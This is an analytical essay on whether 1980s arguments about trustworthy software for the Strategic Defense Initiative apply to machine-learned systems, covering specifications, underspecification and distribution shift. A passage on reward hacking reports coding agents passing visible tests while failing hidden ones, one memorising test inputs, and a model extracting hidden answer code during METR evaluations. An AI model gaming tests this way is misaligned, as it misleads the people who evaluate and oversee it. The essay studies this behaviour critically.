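# Which 1980s software-reliability arguments apply to machine-learned systems

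## The 1980s arguments and the systems they are now applied to

In the 1980s a number of computer scientists argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the United States' plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. They said that the program would be larger than any before it, that nobody could write down exactly what it had to do or test it under realistic conditions, and that an opponent would be working to defeat it. The United States never built the shield, so the argument was never tested in combat. The same reasons now come up in arguments about learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers fitted to data rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Each reason has to be checked separately, because several rest on facts about hand-written programs that may not hold for learned ones.

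### What SDI asked of its software

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Such a defense would need software to coordinate satellites, radars and interceptors. Parnas (1985) listed that software's tasks in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. It had to give warning of an attack, work out where the attack came from and where it was heading, compute the missiles' paths, and tell warheads from decoys. It also had to assign sensors and weapons to targets, control each weapon in detail, and judge after each attempt whether the target had been destroyed. Interception would continue throughout the flight, as the missiles climbed and coasted through space and as the warheads fell.

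*A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams's 1990 thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the scale of the task: thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all to be handled in about 30 minutes, the time a Soviet missile took to reach an American target. The 1983 estimate of the software's size was 10 million lines of code. By the time of the thesis, some analysts put it at more than 40 million.

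### Who objected, and to what

David Parnas had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft and had no general objection to weapons work. Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, says that the SDI office invited him to join its panel on battle-management computing in May 1985. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. The first seven discuss why software is unreliable, why the battle-management software would be worse, and why better methods, automatic programming, mathematical proof and the artificial intelligence of the day would not solve the problem. The last criticizes how the Pentagon funds research. His conclusion about the battle-management software was that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

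*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported the story two weeks later and included a reply from Commander James Offutt of the SDI office. Offutt conceded that current techniques of writing programs would probably not be reliable enough. But he said that SDI was a research programme and that the panel's job was to find new techniques. He was also convinced that computer simulation could make testing realistic.

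Parnas was not the only critic. Smith (1985) wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. He argued that a program can be "proven correct" and still not do what anyone intended, because the proof compares the program with a model of the world, not with the world itself. Brian Cantwell Smith was the first president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace to a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. CPSR's members told the public that code of this size and complexity could not be trusted, that no one could test it, and that an unexpected form of attack might defeat it anyway. They circulated Parnas's essays, though he did not share all their objections to military computing.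 Herbert Lin, a research fellow at MIT, told newspapers that "no program works the first time", and Lin (1985) made the case in *Scientific American* that December, in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*.

Frederick Brooks, a software engineer as eminent as Parnas, disagreed with him and saw no reason why existing methods could not produce what SDI needed (quoted in Adams). Bowyer (2002) records a debate at MIT in which Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel Parnas had left, and Charles Seitz argued against Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum that SDI was feasible.

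To some extent the two sides were answering different questions. Brooks asked whether engineers could build the system. Parnas asked whether anybody could *know*, before the war, that it would work, which he called "absolutely impossible" at the debate, according to Bowyer in *Video Review*. They also had different standards in mind. Parnas took Reagan's words at face value, and a shield that makes nuclear weapons obsolete needs extremely high confidence. Cohen, as Adams reports, thought any progress toward a defence would be a major accomplishment. A system that turns out to work does not refute a conclusion about what people can know in advance. An argument that depends on a very high standard also has little bearing on systems that nobody holds to one.

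Congress asked its technical advisers to look into it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) came out closer to Parnas than to Brooks: dependable software would be a "formidable challenge", because of the difficulty of testing it realistically. (Parnas sat on the study's advisory panel, but so did Seitz.)

### The six characteristics

Parnas's case rests mainly on six characteristics of the battle-management software. Each supports at least one of four arguments, which concern size, missing specifications, the limits of testing, and opponents who adapt.

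| Characteristic of the software | Argument it feeds |
| --- | --- |
| It must identify, track and aim at targets, and reject decoys, whose characteristics nobody can know for certain before the battle | Specification; adaptive opponents |
| It runs on a network whose channels and surviving parts nobody can predict, because the attacker may disrupt them | Adaptive opponents |
| Nobody can test it under realistic conditions before its first use | Testing |
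| Its period of service is too short for people to step in or to correct the program | Testing |
| It must meet absolute deadlines under a load that nobody can predict, even for the worst case | Specification |
| It joins many sensors and weapons, each with large software of its own, which different people will go on changing | Size |

The matching is a little rough. The enemy is a factor in almost every row. The unpredictable load in the fifth row, for instance, depends on what the enemy sends, so it could also go under adaptive opponents. Size, the feature that most impressed the public, has one row. Parnas wrote that the other technical characteristics would make the system harder to build than its predecessors, whatever its size.

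### How engineers make a learned system

Take a program that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey image, 28 pixels by 28, which comes to 784 numbers between 0 for black and 1 for white. Its output is ten probabilities, one for each digit. A programmer could try to write rules for this (an eight has two closed loops, and so on). In a learned system the programmer instead writes a formula with blanks in it. One of the simplest that works gives each digit *k* a score,

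*s*ₖ = *b*ₖ + *w*ₖ,₁*x*₁ + *w*ₖ,₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ,₇₈₄*x*₇₈₄,

where the *x*'s are the pixels. It then turns the scores into probabilities by taking *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of all ten results. The *w*'s and *b*'s are the blanks. They are the model's parameters, 785 for each digit and 7,850 altogether.

Training sets the program's parameters from labelled examples, without anyone telling the program what each digit looks like. Someone collects, say, 70,000 images, labels each with the digit its writer meant, and sets 10,000 aside. Training uses the other 60,000 and tries to reduce a number called the loss. A common choice of loss for a single image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the program currently gives to the right digit. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if *p* is 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. The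 training procedure averages the loss over a batch of images, calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that average, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then does the same with the next batch, thousands of times.

The 10,000 images put aside are the held-out test set. If the finished program gets 9,200 of them right, 92% is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new images from similar writers, pens and scanners, because the test images played no part in training. We can infer very little from it about the program's accuracy on other kinds of images.

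The same procedure, applied to text, produces a language model, which has billions of parameters and learns to predict the next fragment of a word. Its makers then usually train it further on ratings of its answers. An agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that carries out the actions the model writes, such as running a command or sending a message, and returns the results to the model as new input. An early mistake can therefore spoil everything after it.

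### Fault, failure, correctness, reliability, safety

A fault is a defect in a design, and a failure is a departure from required behaviour that a fault can cause. A payroll program that stores years as two digits has a fault from the day somebody writes it, but does not fail until January 2000. These terms are harder to apply to the digit reader. If it takes a crossed seven for a two, that is clearly a failure, but the fault is hard to identify. The training images may have included too few crossed sevens. All 7,850 parameters contributed to the answer, and there is no line of code that an engineer could correct.

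A program is correct if it meets its specification. A specification is a statement of what the program must do, precise enough to judge whether a given behaviour is right. A correct program can still be bad if its specification is bad.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, for a stated time or number of uses, in a stated environment. For the digit reader, it is about 0.92 per image in the environment that the test set came from. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. Adams points out that a defence 99.9% effective against 10,000 missiles would let ten through. A defence as reliable as the digit reader would let through 800. Adams also reports that when Brooks asked how good is good enough, Parnas's answer required evidence as well as performance: to be good enough, "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is".

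Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it is a property of the whole system in use. Uber (1988) writes in *Software System Safety*, a report for NASA, that software is not hazardous in itself but can create hazards through the hardware it connects to. The digit reader, with the same parameters and the same 92%, is harmless if it sorts old postcards but dangerous if it reads doses off prescriptions. Engineers usually cite the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s.

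### When an argument transfers

A 1980s software-reliability argument applies to learned systems if its premises are true of them and its conclusion still follows from those premises. Checking both conditions prevents the common mistake of assuming that the old reasons for a conclusion apply to a new system because the conclusion looks true of it.

Parnas's opening essay makes a good trial. He wanted to explain why bridges and amplifiers are more dependable than programs. Put as premises, his explanation runs roughly like this:

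- If continuous functions describe a system, small changes in its input cause correspondingly small changes in its output, so it can hold no hidden surprises.
- Where a system is not continuous, engineers can still rule out surprises by testing every state, provided that the states are few or that the system consists of many copies of a small part.
- Software is not continuous, has an enormous number of states, and has no such repetitive structure.

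So the traditional ways of ruling out surprises are not available for software.

The argument's premise about software is almost entirely false for the digit reader. The program's probabilities are continuous functions of the pixels, built only from sums, products and exponentials. (A digital computer rounds its numbers, but too finely to matter here.) The program also repeats the same multiplication and addition many times. If the rest of the argument were sound, learned systems should be more like bridges than ordinary programs are.

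The premise about continuity is too weak. A continuous function can't jump, but it can be very steep, and Parnas's argument needed a limit on the steepness. Suppose the program gives odds of 10 to 1 that an image shows a three and not an eight, and the parameters for the two digits differ by 0.5 per pixel on average. If every pixel changes by one hundredth of the brightness range in whichever direction favours the eight, the gap between the two scores shrinks by 784 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3.92. This divides the odds by *e* to the power 3.92, or about 50, so the program now favours the eight by 5 to 1. A person looking at the two images would probably see no difference. Bridge engineers rarely meet this problem because they know how steep their functions are and keep the parts within a known operating range. Repetition in the program's structure does not help much either. Testing one cell of a memory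 chip gives evidence about the others because every copy does the same job, but each multiplication in the digit reader uses a different parameter.

Parnas's argument from continuity therefore does not apply to this program, because it relies on a premise that was true of the programs he knew but is false here. His conclusion may well still hold, but it needs other support, and the calculation about steepness suggests where to look for it.

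### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Most of the 1980s arguments need more than the definitions and arithmetic that were enough for that trial. *Speaking as scientists*, a comparison of how two professions answered Reagan, notes that physicists could treat the shield as a set of simple systems under physical laws, while computer professionals had to talk about complex systems and how people produce them. Parnas cited "all of our experience" when he wrote that difficulty grows with the size of a system and the number of its interfaces. New experience could in principle overturn that claim.

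A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of, but it can't establish that a machine in the field meets them. An experiment shows what particular systems did under particular conditions. Offutt's simulations would have been evidence of this kind. They could have shown how the software handled the attacks its testers had imagined, but the objection was about the other attacks. A service record gives the rate of failure in real use, which is often what people most want to know, but only for that use and that version of the system. The favourite example of SDI's defenders was the telephone network, which had run for years in conditions its engineers understood, with no one trying to destroy it. An accident report can establish that a certain route to disaster exists, but it can't establish how often to expect the disaster, because it doesn't cover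 the times when the system ran without an accident.

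## The conceptual argument from missing specifications

Parnas's argument about requirements began with ordinary Navy software. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to build a second version of an existing Navy program, to show that academic methods worked on real military software. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Its first rule was that the team must finish a complete "black-box" requirements document, which states what the program has to do, as seen from outside, but not how, before designing anything.

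Parnas reported that his team could write documents like this. The hard part was deciding what to put in them. Often they couldn't decide until they had a system to play with, and it was easy only when they had built something similar before. (One module had to hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape from the rest of the program. It was unexpectedly hard to design, because nobody had designed one before.)

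Applied to SDI, the argument goes like this:

1. Reliable software needs a complete statement of its requirements.
2. Only people who have built a similar system can make the decisions that go into the statement.
3. Nobody had built anything like SDI's battle management, and nobody knew what the targets and decoys would be like.
4. So nobody could write the statement, and neither the builders nor anyone trying to prove the program correct would have anything to aim at.

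The second step is stronger than what Parnas wrote, which was only that the decisions are hard without experience. A program that aims weapons has assumptions about its targets built into how it recognises them, how often it reads its sensors and how it filters out noise. If the enemy can change the targets on the day of battle, no amount of effort beforehand will get those assumptions right, and this supports the stronger claim.

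### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy (1985), a Stanford professor and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in a letter in July 1985 that the critics had "no basis in computer science" for predicting failure. His draft *Computing for SDI* (1985) argued that the missing requirements weakened the critics' own case. What the software had to do depended on which devices would detect the missiles and which would destroy them, and both were still being researched. The critics could therefore argue only in general terms, and their figure of 10 million instructions was as good or bad as any other. His *Statement on SDI* (1985) added in August that engineers could work out the software requirements once somebody had defined the system more fully.

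McCarthy was right that undetermined requirements can't support a claim of impossibility, because someone who doesn't know what a program must do doesn't know that nobody can write it. But his own optimism was also a forecast about an undefined system. In the July draft, he gives a determined effort by first-class people "excellent chances of success". By December he had started another *Statement on SDI* (1985), in which he concedes that nobody can fully estimate the software's feasibility until there is a definite proposal.

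His reply also treats all the missing requirements alike. The United States could settle some of them by choosing its sensors and weapons, but the rest depended on the Soviet Union, which had good reason to keep its decoys secret. McCarthy recognized that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, but someone would still have to specify which adaptations were right.

Like SDI's other defenders, McCarthy pointed to the telephone network. He put AT&T's switching program at 50 million lines in the letter (about 10 million in the draft), and it worked as soon as AT&T turned it on. But telephone companies had been switching calls for decades before they wrote a program to do it, so the example looks more like evidence for Parnas's second step than against it.

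### Meeting a specification and missing the intention

Even a finished specification may not describe what its writer wanted. Smith shows this with a program that, given a number C, must produce factors A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes it, proves that it meets this specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. He adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

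If both factors must be greater than 1, the program has no valid answer for 13, and the specification doesn't cover that case. For 12, the program may return either 2 and 6 or 3 and 4, and perhaps the user cares which.

Smith thinks specifications for almost anything leave requirements unstated. He imagines ordering a refrigerator from a supplier, with a contract that fixes its temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. A cold plastic bag might satisfy the contract, and so might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or flings things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. Nobody can list every such possibility. Contracts work anyway because both sides read them with common sense, which the programs of 1985 didn't have.

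Smith's argument is a problem for Parnas as well as for his opponents. Parnas believed that experienced people could write complete requirements. If Smith is right, nobody ever has, and every reliable program came from an incomplete statement of requirements. The first step of Parnas's argument is then too strong. Engineers seem to need a reasonably good statement, plus people who understand its purpose and fill its gaps sensibly as they build.

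### Examples and a loss instead of a specification

A learned system has neither a complete specification nor people filling the gaps line by line. Berry teaches requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what programs should do. In *Origins of RE for AI*, Berry (2023) recalls asking doctoral students in artificial intelligence what a specification for such a system would be. A student told him that developers keep revising the system until its scores are good enough. When Berry asked how they know what is good enough, the answer was "We guess!"

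What the developers do have is a set of examples and a loss. For *n* examples, each with an input *x*ᵢ and a right answer *y*ᵢ, training looks for a function *f* that makes this average small:

R(*f*) = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + ℓ(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example, such as the −ln *p* of the digit reader, and R(*f*) is the empirical risk. The formula is precise, but it depends on *f* only at the *n* training inputs. Two functions that agree on those inputs have the same empirical risk, however much they differ elsewhere.

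Suppose that a hundred pixels near the edge are black, and so equal to 0, in every image used to train the digit reader. The parameters for those pixels always multiply 0, so changing them doesn't change the loss, and training leaves them at their starting values. Programmers commonly draw the starting values at random, using a number called the seed. The held-out test images have black edges too, so differences in these parameters from one seed to another don't affect the test results.

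Now a new scanner leaves a white band across those hundred pixels. If the parameters for a three and an eight differ at those pixels by random amounts of about 0.3, the band typically shifts the gap between the two scores by 0.3 × √100 = 3. That multiplies or divides the odds by about 20, depending on the seed.

Still, the digit reader works, although nobody wrote down what makes an eight an eight. Engineers have built image recognisers and language models in the same way, from examples of things that people can recognise but can't define. The claim that a system cannot be built without a specification is therefore false as a general claim. Because learning starts from examples, it also got past an obstacle that Parnas saw in automatic programming, which needs a trustworthy specification to start from.

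Learning from examples would not have made SDI work, though. Training would have required correctly labeled recordings of Soviet decoys in flight. Parnas asked whether any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys by watching them. Without such an expert or some other source of labels, there is no labeled data to train on.

### Many programs with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the first broad empirical answer to how much the choice among equally good functions matters in practice. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different programs that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

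The paper's simplest example is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 1.5%.

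They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image recogniser, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs of copies disagreed about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, since the copies were right on only 26% of the unusual photographs and two wrong copies can give different answers. Copies of a larger system trained on far more data disagreed less often, but their disagreement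 still rose from 9% on the ordinary photographs to 25% on the unusual ones.

The medical case is more worrying because the developers intended the program for real use. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. For the four types of camera in the training data, two of the versions gave probabilities that matched the true rate of disease about equally well. For a fifth type they behaved quite differently, so a hospital with that camera would have received one or the other by chance.

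These systems are old now, and larger models seem to vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that language models trained from different seeds gave to the next token. Late in training, predictions converged again across seeds for the larger models but not for the smaller ones. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if they are freer to differ where training examples are scarce.

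That result is less certain for the largest models, because repeating a whole training run is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 45 new runs for studying the effects of the seed, but its largest model has 410 million parameters. Models with the same score can also disagree on many individual predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two versions of a model that are each right 60% of the time but share only 20% of their predictions. That is the smallest possible overlap, so the example is best read as an extreme case, not a typical one.

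### Checking has become harder

Parnas's other conclusion, that nobody can check a program without a specification, applies even more strongly to machine-learned systems. If a hand-written program has no specification, a reviewer can still read the code, and the programmer could explain the purpose of most lines. The digit reader's parameters have no such purposes. Any check has to compare the program's behaviour with some outside statement of what is right. The usual substitute for that statement is a score on held-out data, which can't distinguish between the 50 copies of ResNet-50.

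Parnas returned to the subject in a 2019 letter that Berry quotes. Neural network researchers had told him with apparent pride that their devices sometimes surprised them, and he thought that "a good engineer would feel shame not pride". Berry considers this a lost cause. He would rather change what counts as a specification, so that it sets measurable levels of acceptable behaviour, and then test statistically whether the system meets them. That is a sensible way to check any behaviour that someone has thought to measure, but it doesn't cover the fifth camera unless someone thinks of that case.

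A newer difficulty is what researchers call reward hacking, in which a system built to raise a measured score does so by means its designers didn't intend. The problem is the same as with Smith's factoring program, except that the system arrives at the unwanted answer while raising its score, without anyone having written it into the code.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) separates the specification from the score. In the experiment, coding agents received 30 programming jobs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Each came with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which the agent could run as often as it liked. A second, hidden set tested the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would check both in one query. The hidden tests added no new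 requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did far worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for jobs under 10,000 lines and 100 for jobs over 25,000 lines. Instead of a compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably due to ordinary mistakes. Mistakes are the usual explanation when parts of a human programmer's code pass their separate tests but fail together, and the smaller gaps in stronger models fit this explanation. The distinction matters little to Parnas's argument, because the visible tests were misleading either way, and the experimenters could show this only because they had a specification from which to write better tests.

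The evaluation group METR (2026) had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counts a success as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

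| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The figures all describe the same model, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Choosing a row of the table means deciding what the tasks required, and no one can settle that by running the tests.

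Specifying a single wrong act avoids part of the difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a loophole in each of 89 coding environments and automatically detects when an agent uses it. This does not require a complete account of good work. But the method does not detect the use of loopholes that nobody planted, and the agents in METR's tests found their own.

### Written rules for a model's behaviour

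OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its own. These are the closest things language models have to a requirements document. Both companies already had working models when they published them, so they could play with the system before deciding how it should behave, which Parnas thought made such decisions possible.

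Documents of this sort are written in ordinary language and need interpreting. Smith's example of a soldier fits them rather well. The soldier's last instructions are to obey his commander, help his fellow soldiers and, above all, do his country honour. Nobody can follow those instructions blindly, and an army may punish a soldier who tries. Smith thought programs couldn't work from such instructions because programs lacked common sense. That premise is now considerably weaker, because language models can often apply a general instruction to a case that its author never listed.

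Having written rules for a model doesn't mean that anyone can check the result. Suppose the rules call for both honesty and kindness, and a user shows the model a bad poem. Two careful graders could disagree about the same reply without either of them misreading the rules. The document is then a guide for the model but not a specification, since it isn't precise enough to settle whether the reply was right. Training also still uses examples, ratings or scores rather than the document itself, and these can differ from the rules, as SpecBench's visible tests differed from its written specifications.

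Giving a model the same instruction many times and checking whether it does different things is an easy way to look for gaps in a specification, but experiments on short programming tasks suggest that it would miss many of them. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, a paper from July 2026, researchers gave coding models incomplete task descriptions and took ten programs from each model for each task.

 

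*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that, on one standard set of problems, all ten programs behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of these tasks, depending on the model. In those cases the model had settled on one reading, often not the intended one, and nothing in its answers showed that the description was incomplete. To find gaps like these, someone who knows what the instruction was for has to examine what the model did.

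## The conceptual argument that correctness is relative to a model of the world

On 5 October 1960 a new radar station at Thule, in Greenland, detected the rising moon, and the signals looked like a missile attack on North America. The station was the first of three in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) and had gone into service only days before. Its antennas sent out two fans of radar pulses, one above the other, and a computer estimated the path of anything that crossed them. Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history for the Air Defense Command, reports that an object appeared in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. At the headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the alarm went to level five, the highest at the time.

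Accounts differ on how close this came to disaster. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) puts the reported certainty of an attack at 99.9% and notes that descriptions of the reaction conflict. Two official histories, one by Ray and the other *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, give a calmer account in which the computer predicted no impact points, so NORAD treated the alarm as false. Both drew on military records and are probably more accurate, though official historians had little reason to make the episode sound worse than it was.

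The Air Force's requirement of November 1957, as Ray summarises it, was for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary doesn't mention the moon. Moon echoes were already known, because the US Army had bounced a radar signal off the moon in 1946, an event that the engineers' society IEEE commemorates. But apparently nobody had connected them with a radar for detecting missiles. Six months after the alarm, *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), from the Pentagon's research office, ODDR&E, called moon echoes a nuisance.

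### Program, model and world

Smith opened his Budapest paper with the Thule alarm and asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented it. He thought it would not, for a reason that applies to many systems besides radar.

Before anyone writes a program, they have to decide what sorts of things it will deal with and which features of those things matter. Smith calls the result a model. A program that gives drugs to patients might represent a patient by weight and leave out musical taste. Every model has to omit nearly everything, because nobody could calculate with all of it. But the program's actions affect the actual patient, including whatever the model omitted.

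One of Smith's examples is a traffic light that detects waiting vehicles by their metal. Suppose its specification requires that every waiting vehicle get a green light within a minute, and the model defines a vehicle as any piece of metal large enough to trigger the detector. A programmer could prove that the program meets this specification, but a cyclist whose bicycle contains too little metal might still wait for hours.

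The proof would be sound, but it would compare the program with a specification written in terms of the same model. Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", meaning that two descriptions agree with each other. If they disagree, the proof fails, but the failure doesn't show which one is wrong. Someone could discover the fault in his factoring program's specification by trying the program on 14. The moon's omission would be harder to discover, because someone checking the Thule software against its specification would have had no reason to think of the moon.

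The simulations that Offutt expected to make SDI's testing realistic have the same limitation. A simulation of the sky at Thule would have included missiles and meteors but probably not the moon. Proofs and simulations both test the program against a model of the world. They don't test how the model relates to the world, and Smith said that "we have no theory" of that relationship.

### The objection that all engineering uses models

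The logician Barwise (1989) argued in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that the limits of program proofs are those of applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is useful to the extent that the model fits what it describes, and people learn how well it fits from experience rather than proof. Bridge designers rely on models too, and people still drive over their bridges. Barwise thought that models of computers themselves were in good shape, but models of their surroundings and users less so. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling what users believe and want, and he cited Smith on the need for models of users and surroundings.

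Smith had largely conceded the general point. He said that all thinking relies on partial models, including that of a general with a few seconds to decide about a nuclear attack. But he answered that people normally discover a bad model by using it. They accept a program because it has worked for a good while in its intended setting, and they allow for failures along the way. SDI would never, "God willing", have such a trial.

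BMEWS did get its trial, and Ray records more false alarms after the one caused by the moon. Some came from vehicles driving near the antennas, and others from equipment that technicians used to maintain the receivers. Engineers fitted the vehicles with suppressors and moved the equipment into screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments began to set off the system, and it needed another modification in July 1961. The Soviet Union had launched only two satellites and the United States none when the Air Force wrote its requirement, so this last problem arose partly because the world had changed after the designers described it.

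In each case a false alarm from the station revealed the gap, and people had time to recognise the mistake. Wright points out that other surprises may be too rare to have happened yet.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objected that Smith had claimed too much. Some programs have no gap between model and world. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, is about mathematics, so a proof about the numbers is a proof about what the user cares about. Ladkin also borrowed an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If designers could know the world only through their models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. Since they sometimes can, they must have some other access to the world.

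The first objection limits Smith's claim but doesn't help SDI. Ladkin agreed that, for a missile-warning system, nobody may be able to establish precisely whether its behaviour matches what its users intend. The second objection matters more for learned systems, because training data provide access to the world that doesn't depend entirely on a programmer's description of it. But the data come from a particular part of the world at a particular time.

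### Distribution shift

Let *x* be an input and *y* its right answer. Statisticians describe the source of the training examples by a probability distribution P(*x*, *y*), which gives the frequency of each combination of input and answer. A second distribution, Q(*x*, *y*), describes the examples the system receives when people use it. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ, which can happen in three ways that often occur together.

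- **The inputs change.** P(*x*) differs from Q(*x*), but the right answer for a given input stays the same. A phone app that learned to name trees from summer photographs meets bare branches in January. An oak is still an oak.
- **The label frequencies change.** P(*y*) differs from Q(*y*), but examples with a given label look the same as before. Suppose a set of symptoms is ten times as common in people with flu as in other patients. If 1% of patients have flu, someone with those symptoms has about a 9% chance of having it. In an epidemic, when 20% have flu, the chance is about 71%. A program trained in summer will give answers that are far too low.
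- **The relation between inputs and labels changes.** P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the input, differs from Q(*y* | *x*). A program sorts household rubbish from photographs and has learned that yoghurt pots go to landfill. Then the council starts recycling them. The pots look exactly as they did, and the program is now wrong about all of them.

Even a mild shift in the inputs can do a lot of harm if a program is weak on cases that used to be rare. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on common cases and 60% accurate on rare ones. When rare cases make up 1% of the total, its overall accuracy is

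0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.9861, or 98.6%.

When they make up 20%, it is

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.912, or 91.2%.

The error rate has risen more than sixfold, from 1.4% to 8.8%, although the classifier has not changed. A test on 10,000 examples from the original source would have contained only about 100 rare cases, but these would have produced about 40 of the roughly 139 errors. Anyone who counted them separately would have seen the weakness, and could have predicted the accuracy at any other rare share *r* from the formula 0.99 − 0.39*r*. This works only for the kinds of cases that the test contained. If it contained no examples of the moon, it provides no accuracy figure for them to put into the formula.

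### What the theory can promise

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, gave the best-known bound on how much worse things can get. For a classifier *h* that answers yes or no,

*e*_Q(*h*) ≤ *e*_P(*h*) + ½*d*(P, Q) + λ.

The left side is the error rate in use, which is what people want to know. The term *e*_P(*h*) is the error rate on the training distribution, which a held-out test estimates. Any two classifiers that the method could have produced disagree on some fraction of inputs from P and some fraction of inputs from Q, and ½*d* is the largest difference between those two fractions over all possible pairs. The term λ is the smallest total error, *e*_P plus *e*_Q, that any single available classifier could achieve.

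Let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ. In use, *h* can be wrong only where it disagrees with *h*\* or where *h*\* is wrong. By the definition of *d*, the two disagree at most ½*d* more often in use than on training data. On training data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most *e*_P(*h*) + *e*_P(*h*\*) of the time. Combining these limits gives the bound.

Nobody can know λ in advance, because it depends on the right answers in use. Engineers can begin to estimate *d* once a system is in place, because that takes only unlabelled inputs, but the rubbish sorter shows why this isn't enough. Suppose 30% of the items now belong in a different bin, but the items themselves don't change. A sorter that was perfect before the change is now wrong 30% of the time, yet *d* is zero and monitoring the photographs would not reveal the change. λ is at least 0.3, because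 any classifier must be wrong about those items under either the old rules or the new ones.

For large neural networks, the bound is often too loose to use. Training can produce networks that agree on familiar inputs but disagree widely on others, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated photographs. This disagreement makes *d* large, and the bound on the error rate may then exceed 100%. The bound helps show where errors can arise, but engineers still have to measure the actual error rate.

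### Measured drops

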